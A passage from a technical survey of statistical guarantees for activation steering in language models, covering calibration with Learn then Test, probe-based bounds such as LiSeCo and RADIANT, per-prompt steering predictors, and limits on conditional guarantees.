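Their fix starts from a threshold known to keep the error rate below the limit by some margin, and searches only a short distance beyond it. By symmetry, a new question's score falls among the next $h$ calibration scores above the safe threshold with probability at most $h/(n+1)$. The developer can therefore calculate in advance how far she can search before the added errors could, in the worst case, exceed the margin. On a set of common-sense questions with a limit of 20%, one model increased the share of questions it answered from 67% to 78%, while its error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.8%.

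Searching near a known safe setting could help with steering, but the calculation does not carry over directly. It relies on each question switching from unanswered to answered only once as the threshold moves, whereas the response to a prompt can go from instructions to refusal to gibberish as steering strength changes. Wang and colleagues also report that, even in the question-answering setting the method was designed for, versions of Learn then Test let the model answer more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons.

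Learn then Test fits steering because it tests each strength separately and doesn't assume any particular relation between them. It can also use what a developer already knows about the shape of the curve. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one way to do this, sequential graphical testing, which initially gives each setting a share of the error probability $\delta$ and, when a setting passes, moves its share to other settings.

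A developer with ten strengths may expect from earlier data that the fourth will work best. She can test that strength at the full 5% error level and, if it passes, test each neighbour at 2.5%. With 500 prompts and a failure limit of 5%, the fourth strength passes with up to 16 failures, and each neighbour then passes with up to 15. If she had split the error level equally over all ten strengths, each could have had only 12. But if the fourth strength fails its test, the procedure stops and approves nothing, even when another strength would have done well.

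### Limiting side effects with a second test

MERA tests accuracy only on the task it steers for. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that steering for one task may damage performance on others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. This is sound advice, but it comes with no error probability, because the effect and the rise in cross-entropy are both estimates.

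A second test can check for side effects. Under the Learn then Test rule for two risks, a strength passes if the larger of its two p-values is at most $\delta/K$, so the developer doesn't have to split $\delta$ between effect and side effect. Cross-entropy is an awkward loss for side effects because it has no upper limit, and for unbounded losses Learn then Test (Angelopoulos et al.) gives only p-values that become exact as the sample grows. A simpler loss is 1 when the unsteered model answered an unrelated question correctly and the steered model gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, which allows the exact binomial test.

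The main drawback is that the developer needs a second set of labelled prompts. With $\delta = 5\%$, the developer needs at least 59 prompts to show that a single strength breaks fewer than 5% of unrelated answers, and 59 is enough only if no answers break. With ten candidate strengths, the minimum is 104. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 299 prompts for one strength and 528 for ten.

In practice some answers will break, so she needs more prompts. If the true rate of broken answers is 2% and the limit is 5%, a strength has about a 90% chance of passing with roughly 350 prompts when it is the only candidate, and with roughly 600 when it is one of ten.

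A good strength also has to pass both tests. If it has a 90% chance of passing each and the two sets of prompts are independent, it passes both only 81% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about a 95% chance of passing each test, which takes around a fifth more prompts in each set.

This takes many more prompts when a group is rare. On SMS Spam, a natural second condition would limit errors on the rarer label, to catch a model that gives the same answer to everything. But that label accounts for only 13.6% of the messages, or about 34 in a calibration set of 250. With MERA's settings of ten candidates and $\delta = 1\%$, getting all 34 right would show only that the error rate for this label is below about 18%.

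If no strength passes both tests, the developer abstains and leaves the model unsteered. How safe this is depends on the guarantee. MERA's guarantee is that steering improves on the unsteered model, so abstaining cannot violate it. Abstaining can violate a guarantee that the model gives dangerous instructions on at most 5% of requests, because the unsteered model may already exceed that limit. If it does, the developer needs another safeguard or has to keep the model out of use.

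## Guarantees about where the activation lands

Testing a steering strength on the model's outputs takes hundreds of labelled prompts, and the resulting bound is on an average over prompts of the same kind. A developer can prove a narrower claim without test prompts by training a probe to predict from the activations whether the text is acceptable, then calculating a shift that moves each activation to where the probe classifies it as acceptable. The weak point of this approach is that the proof covers the probe's score after the shift, while any change in the text depends on how the rest of the model uses the activation.

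### A bound on the probe score at every layer

In *LiSeCo* (Linear Semantic Control), Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) treat text generation as a control problem. They call an intervention "steering" if it only pushes activations in a useful direction and "control" if it forces them into a stated range.

For each layer $t$ they train a probe that estimates the probability that a text is, say, toxic. With $h_t$ for the activation and $w_t$ for the probe's weights, the estimate is $\sigma(w_t^\top h_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an increasing function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer picks a permitted range from $l$ to $u$. Ideally she would then choose the shifts $v_t$ for all controlled layers together:

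$$\min \sum_t \|v_t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad l \le \sigma\big(w_t^\top(h_t+v_t)\big) \le u \ \text{ at every controlled layer } t.$$

A shift at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, through computations too complicated for an exact solution. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore solve a separate problem at each layer and take the activation as it arrives from below. If the probe's estimate is above $u$, the smallest sufficient shift is

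$$v_t^\star = \frac{\ln\frac{u}{1-u} - w_t^\top h_t}{\|w_t\|^2}\, w_t,$$

which has the same form as MERA's. If the estimate is below $l$, then $l$ replaces $u$, and if it is already in the range the shift is zero. The shifts may add up to more than the joint problem would have needed. But the bound still holds at every controlled layer, because each layer corrects whatever the earlier shifts have produced.

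After the shift, the probe's estimate is guaranteed to lie between $l$ and $u$, up to rounding error, at every controlled layer, for every token and every prompt. The guarantee is deterministic and requires no calibration set or assumption about how prompts are distributed. It follows from algebra alone, so it would hold equally for a probe with random weights.

A range of 0 to 0.5% worked best for reducing toxicity and negativity. With this range, the method leaves an activation unchanged only if the probe assigns it a toxicity probability of 0.5% or less. An activation with a probability of 90% has to move by $7.5/\|w_t\|$, and even one with a probability of 10% has to move by $3.1/\|w_t\|$.

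### What happened to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They controlled every layer after the eighth. The tasks were to make text less toxic, make it less negative, and get the model to continue English prompts in Spanish. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language.

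Tests of the guarantee used narrow target ranges centred on values from 1% to 99%. The probe scores landed in the target range for every model and task, as the guarantee implies.

The text followed the requested scores less closely. Lowering the requested score steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative texts, but that share did not match the score, and even the most extreme settings did not remove all toxicity or negativity. Only the language task covered the whole range, from almost no Spanish to almost all Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that being able to read a property off the activations with a linear probe does not necessarily give exact control over it.

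For toxicity and sentiment, the same classifier labelled the probes' training data and scored the final texts. The results therefore show how well the method works according to that classifier's scores, and human readers might judge the texts differently.

The language task also shows that a model can meet the bound on the probe score and still write in the wrong language. On sentences like those in the training data, a language classifier gave Gemma's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. That fell to 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on requests about code, while Llama and Mistral stayed at 0.89 or above on all three. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so it may well have classified French sentences as Spanish. The bound held throughout because the algebra behind it does not depend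 on the kind of prompt.

An appendix to the paper gives conditions under which controlling the activations would also control the text. The probe would have to give the correct score at every activation the model can reach, and the developer would have to learn the probe perfectly from data. Cheng and Amo Alonso call these assumptions strong and say they rarely hold in practice.

### Moving a whole distribution of activations

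*Risk-Aware Distributional Intervention Policies for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RADIANT, a method that computes one shift rule for all undesirable texts and gives a probabilistic guarantee. It works on attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each produce a shorter activation vector. A layer of Llama 2, for example, has 32 heads that each produce 128 numbers.

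The method first uses a linear probe on each head to determine whether to intervene. The probe flags an activation $a$ as undesirable when $\beta + \theta^\top a \ge 0$. Nguyen and colleagues train the probe to minimise the false positive rate plus a multiple of the false negative rate, because they consider a missed undesirable text worse than a needless edit. If enough heads in a layer flag a text, the method edits the heads that flagged it.

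They edit only the one layer whose probes work best. Editing several layers would change the inputs to the later probes, which were trained on unedited activations. LiSeCo has this problem. Its bound holds at the later layers, but the probes there may be less accurate than they were in training.

For each head, Nguyen and colleagues estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the flagged training activations. They then look for a linear rule that changes this distribution as little as possible and makes the probe accept the result with probability at least $1-\gamma$. If the edited activations are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S^2$, their probe scores are Gaussian too, with mean $\beta + \theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|S\theta\|$. A score is then negative with probability $1-\gamma$ if its mean lies $\Gamma = \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)$ standard deviations below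 zero, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. This turns the search into a problem that standard software can solve:

$$\min_{\mu,\,S}\ \|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2 + \|S-\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta+\theta^\top\mu+\Gamma\,\|S\theta\| \le 0.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the ordinary Euclidean length of a matrix when one lists its entries as a vector. From the solution $(\mu^\star, S^\star)$ the method obtains the editing rule

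$$a \mapsto \mu^\star + G^\star(a-\hat\mu), \qquad G^\star = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}(S^\star)^2\,\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $G^\star$ stretches or squeezes the distribution, so activations far from the mean can move by a different amount than those near it.

If a head's flagged activations are Gaussian with the estimated mean and covariance, the method guarantees that a randomly chosen one ends up on the desirable side of that head's probe with probability at least $1-\gamma$. This guarantee applies to one head at a time and does not cover undesirable texts that the method fails to flag.

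### The Gaussian assumption

The assumption that flagged activations follow a Gaussian distribution cannot be exactly true for any model or dataset. The probe flags only activations on one side of its boundary, but a Gaussian always has some mass on both sides. The paper does not discuss this problem.

A weaker guarantee holds even if the scores are not normally distributed. For any distribution whose mean lies $\Gamma$ standard deviations below zero, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a score of zero or more to $1/(1+\Gamma^2)$. At a nominal failure rate of $\gamma = 5\%$, $\Gamma$ is 1.64 and the limit is 27%, which is too high to be of much use. But Nguyen and colleagues tune $\Gamma$ directly and use much larger values. At their usual setting of 15, the limit is 0.44% per head. This guarantee still requires the estimated mean and covariance to be right for new texts, which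 the method does not test on held-out data.

A one-dimensional example shows how such a large $\Gamma$ affects the activations. Suppose the flagged scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and $\Gamma$ is 15. The smallest edit that meets the constraint reduces the spread to zero and puts every activation exactly on the boundary, where the probe as the paper defines it still flags them all. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the edited activations to have at least as much spread as the desirable ones. If the desirable scores also have a standard deviation of 1, the mean has to move from 2 to −15.

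RADIANT's main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two finetuned versions of GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were true and informative. RADIANT raised the share of true answers from 22% to 44% for the original Llama 7B, from 44% to 51% for Llama 3 8B, and from 60% to 74% for Llama 2 13B Chat. An earlier method that adds a fixed shift to selected attention heads reached 28%, 47% and 63%. In a separate test with GPT-2 Large, RADIANT reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 9%.

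The results for different values of $\Gamma$ are the most useful here. In the table below, the middle columns give the values calculated from the Gaussian formula and Cantelli's inequality. The last two columns give the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter Llama's answers that were true and the percentage that were informative. Without intervention, these were 22.2% and 95.5%.

| $\Gamma$ | Failure limit per head, if Gaussian | Failure limit per head, any distribution | True answers | Informative answers |
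|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 3.8% | 28.4% | 92.0% |
| 10 | below $10^{-23}$ | 1.0% | 36.1% | 91.5% |
| 15 | below $10^{-50}$ | 0.4% | 44.5% | 90.8% |
| 20 | below $10^{-88}$ | 0.2% | 43.5% | 84.2% |

Under the Gaussian assumption, the probe accepts practically every edited activation in all four rows. Yet more than half of the answers are false in every row, and the share of true answers varies by 16 percentage points across rows. The guaranteed probability alone does not predict these differences. In practice, $\Gamma$ is a steering strength that Nguyen and colleagues tune by looking at the answers.

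The results may also slightly overstate the method's performance. The paper labels its table of results for different false-negative weights as validation data, but the row for the chosen weight is identical to the headline result. If both come from the same questions, the headline figure is the best result from several weights tried on those questions. At the chosen weight, the probes also flagged 78% of desirable texts on average, so the detection step did little to prevent unnecessary edits.

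### Satisfying the probe without changing the behaviour

A small made-up example shows how a perfect guarantee on the probe can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The coordinate $b$ records whether the text so far is rude ($+1$) or polite ($-1$). The coordinate $a$ determines what the model writes next, which is rude whenever $a$ is positive. Texts usually continue in the same tone, so $a = b$ in 90% of the rude training texts and 90% of the polite ones, and $a = -b$ in the rest.

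The developer trains a linear probe to detect rude text. Since $b$ alone identifies rude text exactly, the best probe has weights $w = (0, 1)$ and its score is $b$. This score also correctly predicts whether the next words will be rude in 90% of cases, so changing it looks like a good way to control the behaviour.

Now the model processes a rude text with activation $(1, 1)$, and the developer requires a score of at most $-0.5$. The smallest shift that achieves this is

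$$v = \frac{-0.5-1}{1^2}\,(0,1) = (0,\,-1.5),$$

and the new activation is $(1, -0.5)$. The score is exactly $-0.5$, as guaranteed. But $a$ is still 1, so the model writes something rude. A stricter bound of $-5$ or $-500$ would change nothing, because the shift never touches $a$.

The developer could have met the same bound by moving in another direction. The average activation is $(0.8, 1)$ for rude texts and $(-0.8, -1)$ for polite ones, so the difference of the means is $d = (1.6, 2)$. Moving against $d$ until the score is $-0.5$ takes a shift of $(-1.2, -1.5)$ and ends at $(-0.2, -0.5)$, where $a$ is negative and the next words are polite. This shift has length 1.92, while the first has length 1.5, so the rule that the shift should be as small as possible excluded it.

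Real models show a similar pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions of the form

$$w_\kappa \propto (\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1} d,$$

where $d$ is the difference of the two class means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\kappa$, the formula gives little weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot from one another. This is good for classification, since such directions are noisy, and it is also why the probe in the example ignored $a$. With a large $\kappa$, the formula returns the plain difference of means.

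Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at equal side effects, measured by how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on neutral text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing. The best steering direction varied with the layer, the texts and the type of intervention, so the difference of means is a sensible default but not always the best choice.

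*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions in which a change in the activation has a large effect on later computation. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Apparently, much of what an ordinary probe picks up is informative about the concept but has little influence on the output.

Other experiments found probe directions with no effect on behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict whether a model will give in and flip its answer. One direction had a score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, and another scored 0.710, but removing either from the activations did not change the behaviour. Removing a third, which scored 0.778, reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish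 a threshold, but they show that statistical significance does not reliably indicate that a direction influences behaviour.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests a check developers can make before steering. Across 24 pairs of concepts, steering worked better where a linear readout aligned with the model's output layer could detect the concept. Some concepts were present in the activations but not detectable by this readout, and for these, steering along the difference of means had no effect.

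### How far a push keeps its meaning

Even a direction that does influence the behaviour may do so predictably only over a short distance. The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* measures this distance using the model's loss on the next token. For a push of strength $\lambda$ along a direction, the change in the loss is approximately

$$g\lambda + \tfrac12 k\lambda^2 + \tfrac16 m\lambda^3,$$

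where $g$, $k$ and $m$ are the first, second and third derivatives of the loss along that direction. "Twice the push, twice the effect" is a fair description as long as the first term dominates. The post therefore looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which

$$\tfrac12|k|\lambda^2 + \tfrac16|m|\lambda^3 \le \varepsilon\,|g|\lambda,$$

with a default tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.5. If $m$ is negligible, this distance is $2\varepsilon|g|/|k|$, so it is short when the loss curves sharply or hardly slopes at all. The formula ignores terms beyond the third order and so does not strictly bound the error.

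In eight small models, the correlation between predicted and measured distance ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. At the common setting of $\lambda = 1$, proportionality failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method in the main comparison, and on 89% when all eight models were included.

Steering can still work outside this range. In an experiment on making a model forget dangerous knowledge, choosing strengths from the predicted distance gave worse results than using a much larger fixed strength. But a developer who has seen the effect of gentle steering cannot infer the effect of steering ten times as strong. This fits the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which a word can become more likely and then less likely as the strength increases.

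This matters for guarantees on a probe because the probe's raw score, before the sigmoid, is exactly linear in the activation at any distance. LiSeCo can always reach its bound, however far it has to move the activation, but the later layers do not respond linearly to such a move. The moves can be large. *RAPTOR* (2026) aimed to push the probes' estimates above 99.99% or below 0.01%, and almost always did. The median strength in its experiments ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the largest was 249.

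### Which links the proofs cover

An intervention succeeds only if the shift moves the probe score, the new activation changes the text, and a judge accepts the text.

| Link | LiSeCo | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| From activation to probe score | Proof for every prompt, token and controlled layer | Proof with probability at least $1-\gamma$ for each edited head, if its flagged activations are Gaussian with the estimated mean and covariance |
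| From probe score to behaviour | Proof only if the probe is correct at every activation the model can reach | No proof, only experiments |
| From behaviour to judged success | No proof | No proof |

A developer who cares about judged success can split her failure rate in two:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{failure, score outside the range}) + \mathbb{P}(\text{failure, score inside the range}).$$

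LiSeCo makes the first term zero, so the second term is the whole failure rate, and the proof does not bound it. To bound it, the developer has to generate text and have it judged. If 25 of 500 prompts fail, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%, even if every probe score was in its range. Proving that activations in the allowed region lead to acceptable text would require bounding the output for every activation in that region, which is a much harder computation.

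### The case for bounding activations anyway

These methods still have the advantage that they need little computation. LiSeCo needs one product of two vectors and one addition per layer. RADIANT computes the edit for each head once, which takes about 50 seconds per head, and then adds 3% to 5% to the time per answer.

LiSeCo's bound also covers cases that a test on outputs misses, because it holds at every token of every reply, including replies to unusual or hostile prompts. No prompt can push the probe score outside the range, which is useful if a developer has good evidence that the probe direction drives the behaviour.

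The bound also helps diagnose failed steering. When an ordinary steering vector fails, the developer doesn't know whether it was too weak or pointed in the wrong direction. If LiSeCo has moved the probe's score to 0.5% and the text is still toxic, weak steering is an unlikely explanation. Probably either the probe's direction has little influence on the output or the probe is wrong about this kind of text. Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend using the method this way to test whether a concept that a probe can read from the activations also causally affects generation.

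A developer can also easily add a test on outputs. She trains the probes, fixes them, and then chooses the upper limit $u$. She might try ten values of $u$ on 500 new prompts and count the unacceptable replies at each. Learn then Test applies as it does to ten steering strengths. If she splits the error level equally among the ten values, each is allowed the same 12 failures for a 5% limit. As with any other steering method, she needs a second loss for side effects, because the smallest shift in the activations may not be the least harmful change to the text.

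## Deciding prompt by prompt whether to steer

MERA abstains for a whole task at a time. A developer may prefer to steer only on the prompts where steering helps. To do that, she needs a way to predict how steering will turn out on each prompt, and some control over how often the prediction is wrong.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, built such a predictor for activation steering. They generated 1.4 million replies by steering three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or answering like a lawyer, on 50 prompts and at many strengths. A language model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the steering in each reply as too weak (the concept is missing), successful, or too strong (the reply no longer answers the prompt). On a sample of 600 replies, these labels agreed well with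 those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The predictor, SteerBoost, lets the steered model write up to six tokens, then runs the unsteered model over the same prompt and tokens. Since the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering. SteerBoost measures these differences at several layers. One measurement, for example, is how closely the change in the activations lines up with the steering vector. An ensemble of decision trees then turns the measurements into a probability for each of the three outcomes.

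Fan and colleagues report accuracy as macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of predictions of that outcome that are right) with recall (the share of cases of that outcome that the predictor finds). For vectors built from a difference of means, macro-F1 was about 0.80 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and 0.69 to 0.72 on concepts absent from the training data. For vectors taken from probes, the corresponding scores were 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.65 to 0.69.

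SteerBoost identified 87% to 93% of the cases where steering was too strong, probably because heavy steering distorts the activations in an obvious way. It was least accurate on successful attempts and misclassified 20% to 37% of them as steering that was too weak.

The paper offers no statistical guarantee. A developer needs to know how often steering fails when SteerBoost predicts success, and she cannot work that out from a macro-F1 of 0.8. She cannot safely rely on the predicted probabilities either. Only 11% to 23% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector, and Fan and colleagues gave rare outcomes extra weight in training so that the predictor would not ignore them. This weighting tends to push the predicted probability of a rare outcome above its true frequency.

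Fan and colleagues mainly use SteerBoost to search for a good steering strength. It ranks the candidate strengths for a prompt by their predicted chance of success, and the model writes full replies in that order until the judge accepts one. With at most 20 full replies per prompt, this search found a successful strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while the models wrote only 11% as many tokens.

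### Predicting behaviour before the first word

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use probes to predict a model's behavior earlier, before it has written anything. A developer could use these predictions to decide when steering is unnecessary, for example when the model is likely to refuse a dangerous request anyway. The probes do not predict the effect of steering.

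The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which wrote an explanation before each answer. Ashok and May trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, in the 18th of 32 layers, to predict which answer the model would give. If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the predicted answer at once. Otherwise the model writes its explanation and answers as usual.

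On 27 classification datasets, this cut the compute needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average and never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Ashok and May say it rose because the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

They also trained probes to predict other behaviours. On a set of malicious and harmless requests, the probe for whether the model would refuse made confident predictions on 83% of prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. On two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable, it made confident predictions on only 15% and 44% of prompts, again with more than 90% right. Predicting whether a reply would follow a required JSON format was harder, with accuracy as low as 84% and no confident predictions on one of three datasets. Probes for whether the model would express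 or show low confidence made a prediction on only about 4% of prompts.

The probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. They were also less accurate when the model wrote longer replies.

The rule Ashok and May use to set their probes' confidence threshold does not guarantee a limit on the error, although they describe the probes as conformally calibrated with a provable limit. They choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on the validation set are right. Wang and colleagues constructed their counterexample for this kind of rule, which picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target on the calibration data without accounting for chance variation in that data.

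Standard conformal prediction would not have given the advertised guarantee either. It returns a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one for at least 90% of all prompts. Suppose the set contains both outcomes on 85% of prompts and a single outcome on the other 15%. A set with both outcomes cannot be wrong, so all the errors, which may make up 10% of all prompts, fall among the single-outcome predictions. Up to two thirds of those predictions could then be wrong.

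### Limiting how often harmful steering gets through

In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) prove a guarantee for a rule that decides case by case whether to steer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They steer the model by rewriting the instruction while the robot works, without changing its activations. Their rule needs only a score for each case, so it would work just as well for activation steering.

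The score $s$ comes from a small network that uses the first camera images and the instruction to predict how much steering will change the robot's success rate. To label the calibration cases, Jeong and colleagues ran the robot with and without steering and counted a case as harmful if steering lowered the measured success rate. They then calibrated on the harmful cases alone, an approach called class-conditional conformal prediction.

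Suppose the calibration set contains $m$ harmful cases. Sort their scores so that $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(m)}$, and set

$$\hat q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

with $\hat q = \infty$ if $k > m$. The system steers only when a new case scores above $\hat q$.

Now suppose the new case is also harmful. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction applies to the $m+1$ harmful scores. The new score exceeds $\hat q$ only if it has one of the top $m+1-k$ ranks, so

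$$\mathbb{P}(\text{steer} \mid \text{harmful}) = \frac{m+1-k}{m+1} \le \alpha.$$

The helpful cases play no part in this argument. A poor predictor still satisfies the bound, but then few helpful cases score high enough to get through. (The paper steers when the score is greater than or equal to $\hat q$. If scores can tie, the inequality has to be strict. Otherwise a network that gave every case the same score would always steer.)

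As before, a finite threshold at $\alpha = 5\%$ requires at least 19 scores, but now all 19 have to come from prompts that steering harms. With fewer, the system never steers. The less often steering does harm, the more calibration prompts a developer needs. Finding 19 harmed prompts takes 190 calibration prompts on average if steering harms one in ten, and 950 if it harms one in fifty.

Nineteen harmful cases is also a bare minimum, because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If the cases are independent, about 14% of developers who calibrate on 19 would get a threshold that lets through more than 10% of harmful cases.

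Jeong and colleagues tested the rule at $\alpha = 10\%$ in simulation and on a real robot arm. The table compares it with steering whenever the predicted improvement is at least zero.

| | Simulation, threshold at zero | Simulation, calibrated | Robot arm, threshold at zero | Robot arm, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases steered | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Helpful cases steered | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

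The calibrated rule stayed within its limit and gave up very little useful steering. In simulation, the robot succeeded 70.9% of the time when the system always steered, 75.0% with the threshold at zero and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold. Calibration prevented harmful steering in about 13% of all cases but raised the success rate by only one percentage point over the zero threshold. This suggests that steering made little difference in many of the cases labelled harmful.

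The labels are estimates from a limited number of runs. When steering has little effect, chance largely determines whether it is labeled harmful, and the guarantee applies to the label even if the label is wrong. Jeong and colleagues also note that the guarantee requires new conditions to follow the same distribution as the calibration conditions.

### How many of the steered prompts are harmful?

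A limit on $\mathbb{P}(\text{steer} \mid \text{harmful})$ does not limit $\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful} \mid \text{steer})$. Suppose steering would harm the output on 40 of 100 prompts and help on the other 60. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the rule may steer 4 of the 40. If the predictor is conservative and the rule steers only 12 of the 60, then steering is harmful on 4 of the 16 steered prompts, or 25%, even though the rule meets its 10% limit.

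The result depends on how many helpful prompts get through, which the guarantee does not cover:

| Helpful prompts steered, out of 60 | Harmful prompts steered, out of 40 | Harmful share of steered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 6% |
| 36 | 4 | 10% |
| 12 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |

It also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of prompts that steering would harm. Bayes' rule puts the two together:

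$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful} \mid \text{steer}) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{steer} \mid \text{harmful})\;\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{steer})}.$$

We can use the error rates that Jeong and colleagues report for their robots to calculate the share of steered cases that were harmful. In simulation, this share was about 30% with the threshold at zero and about 10% after calibration. On the robot arm, it fell from about 17% to under 1%. These are good results, but they depend on the predictor letting most helpful cases through, which the proof does not require.

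The class-conditional bound is enough for a developer who wants to limit the total damage from steering. Under this bound, the system harms at most a share $\alpha$ of all prompts, and in the example it harms at most 4 of every 100. If she wants to tell a user who receives a steered reply how likely it is that steering made the reply worse, she needs the probability of harm among steered prompts.

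She can bound the harmful share of steered prompts directly with the tools for a fixed steering strength. She fixes the predictor and the threshold, collects new prompts, and looks only at those the system would steer. If 20 of 80 independent steered prompts are harmful, the exact binomial upper bound on the harmful share is about 34% at 95% confidence. To certify a limit of 10%, she needs at least 29 steered prompts, none of them harmful. If the system steers only 16% of prompts, she has to collect about 180 prompts to get 29 steered ones. If she tries several thresholds on the same data, she needs the corrections from Learn then Test.

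Ashok and May could have tested their confident predictions this way. Their rule does target the right quantity, the error rate among cases where the system acts.

### Labelling the steps of an agent

A language model acting as an agent, for instance doing household tasks in a simulated home, makes a series of decisions and could be steered at any of them. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) use class-conditional calibration to label each step as successful or failing, so that they can find a direction in the activations that separates the two.

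They first give every step a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. To do so, they let the agent continue from that step many times and average the final results. Then they compute two p-values by comparing $r$ with the rewards of calibration steps. The p-value $p_s$ is small if $r$ is unusually low for a successful step, and $p_f$ is small if $r$ is unusually high for a failing one. With both error limits set to 10%, the rule is

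$$\text{success if } p_s \ge 0.1 \text{ and } p_f < 0.1, \qquad \text{failure if } p_f \ge 0.1 \text{ and } p_s < 0.1.$$

The rule leaves a step unlabeled if both p-values are large or both are small. For a failing step, $p_f$ falls below 0.1 with probability at most 10%, so the rule labels at most 10% of failing steps as successful. The same argument limits the share of successful steps labeled as failing.

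Like the guarantee for the robots, this one is conditional on the truth rather than on the label. If 80 of 100 steps are failing, the rule may label 8 of them as successful. If it also labels 12 of the 20 successful steps correctly, 40% of its "success" labels are wrong.

Kaur and colleagues trained linear probes on the labelled steps of a Llama 2 agent with 7 billion parameters. The probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar tasks in a simulated science laboratory, and 60% to 95% accurate in a simulated home. All the household figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each came from only 20 test cases. If so, they are very uncertain, because 15 correct predictions out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 51% to 91%.

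Finally, they steered the laboratory agent towards success by adding a vector to its activations at the third step. Its accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three methods that use more compute. The guarantee on the labels does not cover this improvement, so a developer who wanted a guarantee for it would have to test the steered agent on new tasks.

### Why no method can promise success on each prompt

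All the bounds so far apply to averages over a set of prompts, but a user who sends one prompt wants to know whether steering works on that prompt.

Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for individual prompts. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves this for prediction sets. Suppose a method predicts whether steering will help or harm by returning a set of one or both outcomes, and the set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on almost every individual prompt. Suppose also that this guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of prompts and outcomes. Then, on almost every prompt that has no chance of occurring twice, the set must include each outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the method must return both outcomes at least 90% of the time on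 these prompts.

The proof compares two worlds that are nearly impossible to distinguish using the calibration data. In world A, steering helps on every prompt. World B is identical except that steering harms every prompt in a tiny region of similar prompts around an arbitrary prompt $x$. A random prompt falls inside this region with probability one in a million.

A developer collects 500 calibration prompts. The chance that any of them falls in the region is at most 500 in a million, or 0.05%. If none does, her data look the same in both worlds, and so does any decision she bases on them. In world B, the guarantee requires her method to include "harms" in its answer for prompts in the region at least 95% of the time. In world A, it must therefore do so at least 94.95% of the time, although steering never does harm there. Shrinking the region brings the 0.05% as close to zero as we like.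 Since $x$ could have been almost any prompt, the method has to warn of harm almost everywhere.

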